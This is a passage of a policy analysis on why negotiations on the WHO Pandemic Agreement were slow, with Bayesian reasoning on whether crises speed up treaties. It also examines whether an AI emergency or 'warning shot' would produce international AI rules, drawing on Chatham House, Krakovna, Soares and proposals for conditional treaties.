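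Lechner and Wüthrich find that countries whose usual treaty terms differ widely tend not to start negotiations, but that these differences do not affect how long talks last once they begin.

Comparing how long treaties take to negotiate can make a helpful crisis look harmful. Suppose governments normally attempt only easy treaties, which take three years, and avoid a harder one. A crisis leads them to try the harder one, and they finish it in five years. The treaty that followed the crisis took two years longer than the others, but it would not have existed without the crisis. The Pandemic Agreement may be such a case. Earlier epidemics had not led the World Health Assembly to open talks on a pandemic treaty, and COVID-19 did so in 22 months.

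No negotiation can be rerun without the crisis, but two cases allow a fairly close comparison. The IHR revision began before SARS and ended after it, and EU members ratified the EU's financing decision much faster in 2021 than they had ratified its predecessor. Both cases suggest that urgency can speed up agreement on a text that governments already know how to write. The Pandemic Agreement has no earlier round to compare it with. COVID-19 very probably put a treaty on the agenda sooner, but it is much less clear that the pandemic made governments negotiate faster once they had started, especially as more than half of the talks took place after the WHO had declared the emergency over.

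### How far one case should change a belief

An invented example shows how much a single crisis can prove. Suppose a severe global crisis has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a binding worldwide treaty within two years under one hypothesis, and a 15 per cent chance under a rival. Someone thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Two years after the COVID-19 alarm, governments have adopted no such treaty.

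The hypothesis gave this outcome a 40 per cent chance and the rival gave it 85 per cent. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, the probability of the hypothesis falls to

0.5 × 0.40 ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.32.

A fall from 50 to 32 per cent is informative but far from a refutation, and it depends on the chosen limits. The Assembly adopted its short amendments to the IHR 28 months after the alarm. If the limit were two and a half years and those amendments counted as a binding agreement, COVID-19 would be a success and the probability would rise instead.

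Under the same rule, the strength of Chernobyl as evidence depends on how it was chosen. If someone had picked it without knowing the outcome, a treaty within two years would raise the probability that crises speed up agreement from 50 to 80 per cent. But if they picked it from a list of crises that led to treaties, they were certain to find a treaty whichever hypothesis was true, and the probability should stay at 50. COVID-19 has less of this problem because it was too large for anyone to leave out, whatever governments did next.

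Few people now defend the simple hypothesis. The more common claim is that crises speed agreement if certain conditions hold, such as a draft being ready and the major powers being willing to work together. Suppose that, under this version, the chance of quick agreement is 60 per cent when the conditions hold and 15 per cent, the same as under the rival hypothesis, when they do not. COVID-19 then counts against this version only if the conditions held in 2020.

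| Version of the hypothesis | Chance it gives to a treaty within two years | Probability after none appears |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 60% | 32% |
| Conditions, with a 20% chance that they held | 24% | 47% |
| Conditions that certainly did not hold | 15% | 50% |

In 2020 governments had no draft pandemic treaty, and the United States and China were quarrelling over the virus's name. People who believe crises speed up international agreement could reasonably say that COVID-19 barely tested their view if they had named these conditions as exceptions beforehand. That defence is weaker if they added the exceptions afterwards, because enough exceptions can excuse any failed prediction.

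The conditions also make the hypothesis less useful to anyone counting on the next crisis to produce a treaty. Suppose they hold in one crisis out of five, and the chance of a treaty is 60 per cent when they hold and 15 per cent when they don't. The chance of a treaty after a random crisis is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 15, or 24 per cent, even if the hypothesis is correct. A government that wants the 60 per cent chance has to bring about the conditions before the crisis comes.

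## Explanations for the delay

Governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement in 42 months, which is not long for a treaty. It is unclear why a pandemic that killed millions of people did not make them faster. They also took 22 months to open the talks after the WHO declared an international emergency, and they have spent almost 17 months on an annex they planned to finish in ten.

There are five common explanations. The table sets out what the record should look like if each were the main cause.

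| Proposed cause | What the record should look like |
|---|---|
| States disagreed over who would pay and who would receive | Quick agreement when nobody has to give up anything scarce, and delay or vague wording when somebody does |
| Attention faded | Fast progress in 2020 and 2021, then slower progress every year |
| The disputed origin of the virus and US-Chinese rivalry | Deadlock wherever both countries must consent, and progress when one of them is absent |
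| Campaigns about sovereignty | Resistance mainly to rules on national health policy, from governments whose voters dislike such rules |
| A weak WHO | Faster agreement in organisations with more money or power |

### Two diagnoses from 2022

In September 2022, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* called the death toll "a massive global failure at multiple levels" and listed ten failures of international cooperation (Sachs, Abdool Karim and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic*). Several concerned information, such as late notification of the outbreak and slow acceptance that the virus spread through the air. Others concerned resources, because poorer countries got too little money and too few vaccines, tests and protective supplies. The commission also criticised weak enforcement of biosafety rules and blamed the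 major powers for failing to work together.

The commission's summary does not rank these failures, and most of them concern how governments fought the disease, not how they negotiated. CIDRAP's *Lancet Commission on COVID-19 response* reports the commission's estimate that better preparation would cost about $60 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of the GDP of high-income countries. The $13 trillion in lost output that Brazil's president and the WHO's Director-General cited in their 2026 letter equals more than 200 years of that spending. The total cost therefore probably did not hold governments back, although they could still disagree about how to divide it.

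In a 2022 analysis for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Welsh drew on international relations research to distinguish the problems that can prevent states from cooperating, because each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | Why cooperation is hard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Each state would like to enjoy the benefit while others bear the cost | Clean air |
| Commitment | A promise that suits a state today may not suit it later | A government that seizes a foreign investment it had agreed to protect |
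| Distribution | States want different terms, because the terms decide who gains and who pays | Which tariffs to cut in a trade deal |
| Coordination | States benefit only if they all settle on the same rule | Air traffic |
| Uncertainty | States cannot see whether others are complying, or cannot tell what the future will bring | Chemical weapons made secretly in a drug factory |
| Norm exportation | Some states want others to adopt their standards | Human rights treaties |

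Welsh mostly disagrees with the many commentators who see pandemics as an enforcement problem and want penalties for countries that neglect their duties. Welsh compares disease with climate change. Rising emissions in a poor country can cancel out cuts made by a rich one, but a weak health system in a poor country does not do comparable damage, because a rich country with good information about outbreaks can protect itself. The poor country gets the same information for free but often lacks the means to act on it.

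She concludes that distribution was the most important problem, followed by commitment and, to a lesser extent, uncertainty about how other states would behave. The usual remedy for a distribution problem is compensation. Under the ozone agreements, for instance, industrial countries created a fund to repay developing countries the full cost of complying. The 2005 International Health Regulations (IHR) required every country to build its ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, but they created no such fund and gave poorer countries only a five-year grace period.

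Welsh wrote this before negotiators had a draft of the Pandemic Agreement, so the talks that followed are a fair test of her ranking.

### Who would pay and who would receive

Her ranking fit the negotiations well. The longest disputes over the treaty concerned technology, money and a guaranteed share of vaccines. When negotiators missed the annex deadline in May 2026, The Jakarta Post's *gridlock as pandemic treaty talks fail to finish* (2026) listed similar obstacles: access to genetic sequences, guaranteed access to vaccines outside pandemics, and how much drug companies should contribute.

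The same dispute arose in September 2026, when UN members met to approve a political declaration on pandemics that had no legal force. Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, reports that the European Union set out "explicit red lines". It objected to passages that favoured compulsory licensing, in which a government lets a manufacturer copy a patented product without the owner's consent, and insisted that technology transfer be voluntary. India said the declaration "must not prejudge" the annex talks. Governments probably argued over the declaration's wording because they expected others to quote it in binding negotiations.

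The quick measures of 2020 mostly fit this explanation too. Central banks lent money they could create, and G20 creditors postponed debt payments without reducing their value. Governments negotiated the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in only two years, after they had moved the sharing of pathogens and vaccines to the pandemic treaty talks.

Two cases fit this explanation less well. The EU's recovery fund shows that states can redistribute money quickly, partly because reluctant contributors got reductions in their payments, the kind of compensation Welsh recommends. The clearer exception is the Security Council's resolution on a global ceasefire, which took five months although its opponents had almost nothing to give up.

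Disputes over distribution also don't explain every broken promise. Exporting vaccines suited India's government while infections there were low, but not in April 2021, when infections were high. This was a commitment problem, which an agreement to divide doses more fairly would not have solved.

Some critics think negotiators made the annex harder to agree on by postponing the dispute. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* argues that firmer duties in the treaty to share technology and know-how would most likely have made the annex talks much easier. That may be true, but the governments that opposed such duties in April 2025 might have refused the whole treaty. The article also points to arrangements for sharing critical data outside the annex. These could prolong the dispute, because a government that can get the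 data elsewhere has less reason to promise vaccines in return.

### Whether attention faded too soon

Governments agreed to negotiate while attention to the pandemic was still high. The World Health Assembly opened the talks on 1 December 2021, days after the discovery of the Omicron variant set off a new round of travel bans. But most of the bargaining over the text happened after the WHO ended the emergency in May 2023.

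The evidence that attention fell is mostly indirect. DeLeo and colleagues measured the pandemic's effect on the American press and Congress, but only for its first nine months. *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes wars, natural disasters and artificial intelligence taking over the UN's annual gathering of leaders. Khalilur Rahman, president of the General Assembly, told the meeting on pandemics, "Sometimes it is easier to pretend that it never happened."

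Governments did not do best in 2021, when COVID-19 was still at the centre of politics, which suggests that attention was not the main cause of agreement. Welsh reports that the World Health Assembly of May 2021 gave the WHO no new authority and did not raise members' compulsory contributions. By late October, governments and other donors had pledged $18.9 billion of the $38.1 billion needed for the international programme for COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines that included COVAX. Governments agreed on the treaty text in April 2025, when public interest was presumably much lower.

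Ebola provides a further test of whether negotiators lacked only a reminder of the danger. According to EconoTimes' *WHO Urges Pathogen-Sharing Rules as Congo Ebola Cases Reach 10,467* (2026), the Democratic Republic of the Congo had more than 10,000 cases when the annex talks resumed on 2 November 2026. Tedros told delegates that the recent outbreaks of Ebola and hantavirus showed why they had to finish without delay (Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026)). WHO reports that the round ended eleven days later with a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027. An epidemic centred on one region frightens distant governments much less than COVID-19 did, but if a reminder were enough, this one should have had some visible effect.

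Fading attention may have contributed to the delay by making national leaders less likely to intervene, an effect that can't be seen from dates alone. EU leaders settled the recovery fund themselves in four days of talks, and could make concessions that their officials could not. The Pandemic Agreement's negotiators were diplomats and health experts. Presidents and prime ministers who were still worried about the pandemic might have overruled them on technology or money, but by 2023 few had a political reason to.

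### The origins dispute and US-Chinese rivalry

In 2020 the WHO's member states asked it to study where the virus came from. Chinese and international experts carried out a joint mission in China in January and February 2021. In March, the same month two dozen leaders called for a pandemic treaty, the experts reported that the virus had most likely passed from bats to people through another animal (Terra Daily). They considered a laboratory leak extremely unlikely.

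The report did not settle the matter. In May 2021 President Biden told American intelligence agencies to investigate, and then asked the WHO for its own "science-based" study. China quickly rejected the request, according to Welsh. That July Tedros created a standing panel of independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO).

The panel depended on what governments chose to share. In March 2023 it examined newly released Chinese data from a market in Wuhan, the city where doctors found the first cases. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* says the data gave further evidence that animals susceptible to the virus had been at the market, but did not identify the virus's source. In June 2025, after 52 meetings, the panel concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals. WHO (2025)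 says China had still not provided hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale, or information about work and safety at Wuhan's laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origins but had not received them. Tedros said that all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, had to remain open.

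A lack of consent clearly kept the origins inquiry from establishing shared facts. But governments adopted the treaty five weeks before the panel published these conclusions, so they evidently didn't need to agree on how COVID-19 began before writing rules for future pandemics. The dispute may still have reduced trust, and it probably made any proposal for independent WHO investigations harder to pass.

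Rivalry between the United States and China is a broader explanation, which accounts well for the Security Council's delay in 2020 but poorly for the slow start of the treaty talks. According to Welsh, when European governments wanted the World Health Assembly to authorise negotiations immediately in May 2021, the United States and Russia slowed them down. The Assembly opened the talks in December, so this opposition delayed them by about six months at most.

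The American departure makes it possible to test how rivalry between Washington and Beijing affected the later talks. The other governments agreed on the treaty text three months after the United States stopped taking part, which fits the rivalry explanation, although other causes probably helped. But rivalry can't be the main obstacle to the annex talks, which have gone on without the United States since July 2025 and are still stuck, mainly on disputes between richer and poorer countries. Ramakrishnan reports that delegates from both groups described the September 2026 round as calm and pleasant despite some tense moments.

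According to Health Policy Watch, Anne-Claire Amprou, the French co-chair of the treaty negotiations, said on the podcast Global Health Matters that the talks repeatedly ran into geopolitical tensions, including wars. These tensions may have slowed the talks and reduced goodwill, but her remarks don't indicate by how much.

### Sovereignty as a domestic cost

The clearest effect of the sovereignty campaigns is in the treaty itself, which explicitly denies the WHO any power to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

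Concerns about sovereignty also shaped some governments' positions. When Italy rejected the amended IHR in 2025, its health minister gave no reason. At the UN meeting in September 2026, the Italian delegation suggested that the amendments and the treaty extended the WHO's role beyond its constitutional mandate and infringed on national sovereignty. Fletcher reports that the delegation also objected to the terms "misinformation" and "infodemic management" because they had no agreed definition.

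At the same meeting, the American delegation complained of "divisive ideologies" in the declaration and of references to the unfinished annex. The draft supported universal access to family planning and sexual health services by 2030, and gender equality in all policies. Including these goals is close to what Welsh calls norm exportation. She had not found it a major obstacle to pandemic cooperation, but warned that adding human rights norms to a treaty could cause significant resistance.

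How long these objections delayed agreement depended on whether other governments were willing to vote. The United States and a few others blocked consensus on the declaration on 25 September. The General Assembly adopted it 17 days later, on 12 October, by 153 votes to three, with Argentina, Israel and the United States opposed (allAfrica (2026)). Slovakia's demand for a vote on the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 delayed adoption by a day at most. Objectors have more influence when negotiators want everyone's support, which is likely to weaken the wording as well as cause delay.

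There is little evidence that sovereignty campaigns, rather than governments' own preferences, caused the resistance. The Biden administration wanted to work with the WHO, yet in 2021 its senior officials did not publicly support higher compulsory contributions or greater powers for the organisation. China's refusal to share evidence about the virus can hardly be attributed to populist campaigns. Most of the 2025 rejections of the IHR amendments were procedural, and the dispute over the annex is about contracts and vaccines, not lockdowns. Sovereignty campaigns may become more important when parliaments have to vote on ratifying the treaty.

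### A weak WHO

In May 2021 an independent panel commissioned by the World Health Assembly recommended much larger compulsory contributions to the WHO. It also recommended giving the organisation the power to investigate independently, and limiting the Director-General to a single seven-year term so that hopes of re-election would not affect decisions. The Assembly set up a working group to discuss reform. It approved a larger budget for 2022 and 2023, but relied on voluntary contributions for the whole increase.

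The WHO could ask China for data but not compel it to provide any, which explains much of what happened to the origins inquiry. The WHO's limited powers are a poor explanation for the slow agreements, however. The Security Council has far greater legal powers than the WHO, and the World Trade Organization could waive its own patent rules, yet both were slow because their members disagreed. A more powerful organisation could not have settled those disagreements for them.

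The way the talks were organised may be a separate cause of the delay. After negotiators failed to finish the annex in spring 2026, Colombia said that extending the talks "makes no sense unless the negotiating method is changed", according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Talks Extended*. Negotiators later scheduled a week of informal meetings for October and asked the WHO for discussion papers on laboratories and databases. The November round still ended without agreement, though one round is not enough to judge a new method.

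### The crisis as the reason for the treaty

All five explanations concern delay in reaching a treaty that might not exist without COVID-19. The link between the pandemic and the decision to negotiate is well documented. Welsh describes how the World Health Assembly considered the independent panel's report on COVID-19 and, at the same meeting, called the special session that opened the treaty talks. The Assembly had not opened such talks after any earlier epidemic.

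However, Welsh credits two earlier diseases, HIV/AIDS and SARS, with preparing the way for the 2005 International Health Regulations. For years before that, states had routinely broken the old rules and failed to update them.

On this reading, even the 22 months before the mandate look less like a failure. The independent review took a year of that time, from the request to the panel's report, and may have been necessary to persuade governments that they needed new rules.

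The pandemic probably also made the treaty harder to negotiate. Welsh argued in 2022 that COVID-19 gave low-income countries an opportunity to bargain for assistance they had long demanded. Rich countries had also just bought up the early vaccines, which gave low-income countries good reason to reject a treaty that did not guarantee them a share. Part of the delay may therefore have come from attempting a more ambitious agreement. A modest treaty on surveillance and reporting might have passed sooner, but it would have left out what many of its members most wanted.

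### Causes that the evidence cannot separate

Disagreement over costs and benefits is the best-supported explanation for the treaty's weak passages and the unfinished annex. It persisted whether attention was high or low, and whether or not the United States was taking part in the negotiations. The effect of the other causes is harder to estimate because several of them affected one another.

Fading attention could have made the dispute over money and vaccines worse. As fear of the disease declined, rich countries may have become less willing to pay for protection against the next pandemic. The treaty's language on waivers and royalties became weaker after October 2023, when the emergency was over. That is consistent with fading attention, but hard bargaining would also have weakened the language.

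The WHO's weakness results partly from the other problems. Governments that disagree about what the organisation should do have little reason to give it more money or power, and its lack of money and power then makes agreement harder. In the American case, rivalry with China is also hard to separate from concern about sovereignty. President Trump suspended funding for the WHO in April 2020, during the quarrel with China, and his administration later attacked the new agreements as a threat to American independence.

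A record of each government's position at every round would help explain the delay. Researchers could compare it with press coverage, deaths and vaccine supplies in that country, and see whether positions hardened when attention fell, when an election brought in a new government, or not at all. Because the annex talks are closed to the press, much of that record is not public.

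## The hope that an AI emergency would force agreement

People who expect an emergency to produce rules for AI usually imagine a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger clear without being the catastrophe itself. Hopeful writers cite COVID-19 as a failure that better preparation could prevent next time, while sceptics cite it as a fair sample of how governments behave.

### Why a crisis might break the deadlock

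Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House argue that talks on AI have stalled because the main players want different things, and that better-designed summits can't change this. In their view in March 2026, the United States had no incentive to restrain an industry it leads. China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves. Many poorer countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting it than restricting it.

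A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction worse than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine financial markets frozen by failing AI systems, or an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target and starts a conflict. Governments would then have to decide quickly, and objectors would find it harder to block a decision. The researchers don't wish for such an event and call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing beforehand.

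Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But these examples don't show that crises produce agreement quickly. States approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, eleven years after the bombings.

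Chesterman is not optimistic about AI either. There has been little action on climate change despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, and on AI there is no consensus and even less willingness to coordinate. He also notes that official interest in AI safety shifted quickly. Governments launched AI safety institutes after a summit in Britain in 2023. Within two years the British and American institutes had new names that dropped the word "safety" or changed the emphasis, and many attendees compared the 2025 summit to a trade show.

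### The conditions for success

Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once:

- **Symmetric harm:** all the major economies had failing banks and frozen credit at the same time.
- **Existing institutions:** governments could give more power to central banks, finance ministries and the G20 instead of creating new bodies.
- **Shared facts:** experts understood how trouble spread from bank to bank, so they could agree on a diagnosis.
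- **Concentrated authority:** emergency powers let a few officials act without the usual approvals.

In their view, COVID-19 had the scale and urgency to bring governments together but did not meet these conditions. They call it "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid". They think a crisis is least likely to produce agreement when its origin is disputed, expertise is politicised and there is someone to blame.

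The pandemic only partly fits this account. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the WHO's weakness, but the much more powerful Security Council was slow too, and governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement without agreeing on where the virus came from. The condition about symmetric harm fits the pandemic best if it includes the burden of the remedy, because countries faced the same disease but disagreed about who should get the vaccines.

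The evidence for the four conditions is also thin. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises chosen for their differences, and only the financial crisis led to major international reforms. One success isn't enough to show which of its features mattered. They acknowledge that people dispute how successful the financial response was, and that poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues' third case, the WannaCry ransomware attack, gives some support to the condition about institutions. In May 2017 WannaCry, which locked computer files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost about $8 billion worldwide, including £92 million for Britain's health service. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no institution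 had jurisdiction or prepared procedures.

Others who have studied warning shots propose five conditions: capable institutions, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, political incentives to cooperate, and a ready-to-use solution. This list matches the pandemic record better because it includes incentives and solutions, both of which were missing in 2020. But including "political incentives to cooperate" comes close to assuming the result, because governments that already want to cooperate have overcome much of what prevents agreement.

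Made-up numbers can illustrate how much preparation might help. Suppose each of Chatham House's four conditions has a 50 per cent chance of holding in the next AI crisis, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Governments can't do much beforehand about whether the harm will be symmetric or the cause obvious, but they can build institutions and decide who will have authority. If doing so raised the chances of the two conditions they can influence to 80 per cent each, the chance of all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. That is more than double, but about five crises in six would still lack at least one condition. The chance of all four could be higher if the conditions tend to occur together.

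### What sceptics conclude from COVID-19

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made an early comparison between the pandemic and a slow AI takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world gradually. Krakovna uses a definition under which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

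Krakovna argues from the response to COVID-19 that a slow AI takeoff may not be much safer than a sudden one without more competent institutions. Many people expect a slow takeoff to be safer because society could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argues that governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had experience of SARS, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the disease as "just like the flu".

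Critics of the analogy argued that most governments acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for AI if the danger grew over years. They also argued that developers can choose not to build or release a dangerous system, whereas nobody can stop every new virus from appearing. Some thought the pandemic was closer to a sudden takeoff, because the virus spread worldwide within a few months of being discovered. Krakovna accepted that the match was uncertain, but pointed out that experts had warned of a pandemic for years, and that the slow part was the long period before 2020 when governments failed to prepare.

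In a later update, Krakovna added evidence on both sides. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid "cancelling Christmas", and several countries banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. However, she believes governments generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus. If so, institutions can improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to ones they have faced, and smaller AI accidents might prepare them for larger ones. Her evidence is mostly about what governments did at home, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they would agree with one another.

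Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, made a harsher argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). His test case is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more infectious or deadlier. Soares argues that this research should be easy to stop because governments often fund it, few people benefit from it, and a pandemic that may have started in a laboratory had just killed millions. Yet governments were nowhere near a global ban. He sees little reason to expect better with AI, which has enormous economic interests behind it and a more abstract case against it.

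Soares considers the reply that experienced advisers will have more influence by the time of an AI crisis. He has some sympathy for it, but says that anyone who relies on it must explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the post's comments that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one. He suggested there was about a 10 per cent chance that governments could behave sensibly on AI. Other commenters proposed limits on nuclear weapons as a harder task at which governments had partly succeeded. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and could put pressure on them. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them,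 and this would make AI very hard to ban.

Another commenter, Fabian Schimpf, questioned whether governments had seen a warning shot. If officials believed the virus came from animals, the pandemic gave them no particular reason to ban laboratory work. This is a serious problem for Soares's test, especially since the WHO's expert panel concluded in 2025 that the evidence favoured natural spread. Rob Bensinger replied that governments had also neglected vaccine investment, which would help against natural viruses too. He added that recognising a possible laboratory leak as a warning takes less imagination than seeing a small AI accident as a sign of much greater danger.

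Soares's evidence is also dated. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. So one government did act on the suspicion of a laboratory leak, but it acted alone and five years after the pandemic began. There is still no global ban on such research, and neither the amended health regulations nor the Pandemic Agreement contains one.

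In replies to Soares, the AI researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah said they expected a warning shot mainly to change how AI companies behave and to bring more work on safety. That may be a better hope than a treaty, because a handful of companies can change their behavior faster than governments can write one. But it gives no reason to expect an international agreement.

One participant, writing as elifland, put rough numbers on the whole chain of events:

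| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot occurs | 75% |
| People concerned about AI risk have a good plan for it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference between disaster and a good future | 5% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.66 per cent. Most of the pessimism comes from the last step, whether any plan could work. The first three steps give a 13 per cent chance that a warning shot occurs and a good plan follows. These are quick guesses, and the plan need not be a treaty, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when several of the steps it requires are fairly likely.

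A warning shot may also change fewer minds than people hoping for one expect. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites research on people sceptical of AI risk. If AI incidents escalated until they had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion of damage, these sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. WannaCry came close to that level of damage and had little effect on international rules. But governments don't have to believe a product could cause extinction to regulate it after it has killed 100,000 people, and they negotiated a tobacco treaty without any such belief.

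### How an AI emergency would differ from a pandemic

Some differences would make agreement on AI easier than agreement on pandemics, and others would make it harder.

| | COVID-19 | An AI emergency | Likely effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whose consent matters most | Nearly all, since a new disease can appear anywhere | The few that host leading developers and chipmakers | Easier, unless one of the few refuses |
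| Goods to divide | Vaccines, tests and treatments | No doses, but access to chips and models | Somewhat easier |
| Finding the cause | Still disputed | Companies hold most of the evidence | Probably harder |
| Benefits of the dangerous activity | Almost nobody gains from an outbreak | Profit and military power | Much harder |
| International body | The WHO, with binding regulations | No equivalent | Harder |

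The small number of leading developers is the best reason to think agreement on AI could be easier to reach. Chesterman writes that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the most important chokepoints, including computing power and the development of models. The United States has used one such chokepoint to restrict access to advanced chips through export controls. Negotiations also tend to go faster with fewer participants, as Moser and Rose found for trade agreements.

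With so few countries involved in an AI agreement, each one has a veto in practice. Other governments could finish the Pandemic Agreement without the United States, but an AI treaty without the United States or China would not cover many of the developers it was meant to restrain.

An AI agreement would have no vaccine doses to divide, which might remove the dispute that held up the pandemic talks longest, but that dispute could return in another form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would reward countries for joining an AI agreement by sharing technology with them or letting them trade in AI products. Countries without leading AI companies might then ask what they would receive for accepting oversight, and when, much as developing countries are asking about sharing pathogens. An AI agreement limited to a few leading states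 could postpone this dispute, though other countries would have little reason to enforce rules they had not helped to write.

It could be very difficult to establish the cause of an AI emergency. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a pandemic caused with the help of AI. Investigators would have to show that someone had made the pathogen, and then that an AI system had helped. Scientists and governments still have not settled the origin of COVID-19. Governments might also be too busy with the disease to deal with AI, while companies continued to develop it.

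Even if everyone knew which system had failed, they might not know why. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that developers can't analyze in detail why an AI's mind failed because they grow these systems through training instead of designing each part. A company's rivals could then blame its carelessness and say that no one else had anything to learn. After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments could trace the radiation to one reactor and knew that other reactors could also have accidents.

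The biggest difference from COVID-19 may be that many governments would still want AI after an accident, whereas in 2020 they wanted the virus gone. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI law. Banks and hospitals might depend on the failed system, so switching it off would also do harm.

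A frightening demonstration could even speed up development. Someone replying to Soares pointed out that governments raced to build nuclear weapons once scientists persuaded them that such weapons were possible. An AI system that broke into a country's power grid would show how dangerous such systems are, but also how useful they would be in war. A government could reasonably draw both conclusions and demand restrictions on its rivals while building more powerful systems of its own.

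AI also has no counterpart to the WHO. Wilkinson and colleagues would give a crisis role to the network of national AI safety institutes, which already test models together. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but Chesterman reports that it first met in July 2026. The WHO gave governments a place to negotiate, but after an AI emergency they might have to spend months deciding where to meet.

An AI emergency looks less likely than COVID-19 to produce a treaty that covers nearly every state. A narrow agreement between a few governments is more plausible, because they would not need the consent of almost two hundred others. Such an agreement would depend heavily on relations between the United States and China at the time.

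### Treaties prepared in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could adopt when a crisis came. States would settle the main duties and definitions beforehand, then choose modules for the rest of the text and adapt them to the emergency. Existing bodies would do much of the monitoring. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in cooling. The United States led the drafting of a text years before enough governments were ready to accept it. Kigali is good evidence that a prepared text can save time, but it was not a sudden crisis that led governments to accept it.

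The pandemic record gives a rough idea of how much time a ready draft could save. A complete draft in January 2020 could have saved most of the 14 months that negotiators spent producing a first one, and the talks might have started sooner. The 28 months of bargaining that followed would have been much harder to shorten. The first draft already included the 20 per cent share of vaccines, and governments still haven't settled its terms.

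Earlier health negotiations give mixed evidence on whether a prepared draft helps governments agree quickly after a crisis. Prepared drafts probably helped them revise the International Health Regulations after SARS, but a draft on sharing influenza viruses and vaccines did not lead to quick agreement when the H1N1 pandemic began. A likely reason is that the revised regulations mostly required countries to report and prepare, while the influenza talks were about who would get scarce vaccine.

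This suggests a weakness in the Chatham House plan. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments could draft texts in calm times and leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and cost sharing, until they approve the agreement or bring it into force. That would make drafting easier, but the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement did something similar when they left pathogen sharing to an annex, and the whole treaty is still held up until that annex is finished. If an AI text left out who must stop and who pays, governments would still have the harder part of the work to do.

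An agreement could let the parts already settled take effect first, so that disputes over the rest don't delay them. The pandemic negotiators deliberately made the settled parts wait, which preserved developing countries' leverage. AI negotiators would face the same choice between a partial agreement soon and a complete one later.

The second part of the plan is to agree on triggers. States would define red lines, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would activate procedures they had already accepted. Within each country, predefined conditions would also activate emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from a company or restrict its operations.

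Pandemic rules already work partly this way, because one official can raise the alarm. But the Ebola alarm of May 2026 came quickly partly because it required so little of governments. A trigger that forced a country to shut down its most valuable AI systems would give that country a strong reason to deny that the trigger's conditions had been met.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that relies on a trigger of this kind. It would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. AI safety institutes would examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Companies would also undergo audits of their security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing their customers used. Scholefield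 and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only with both the United States and China.

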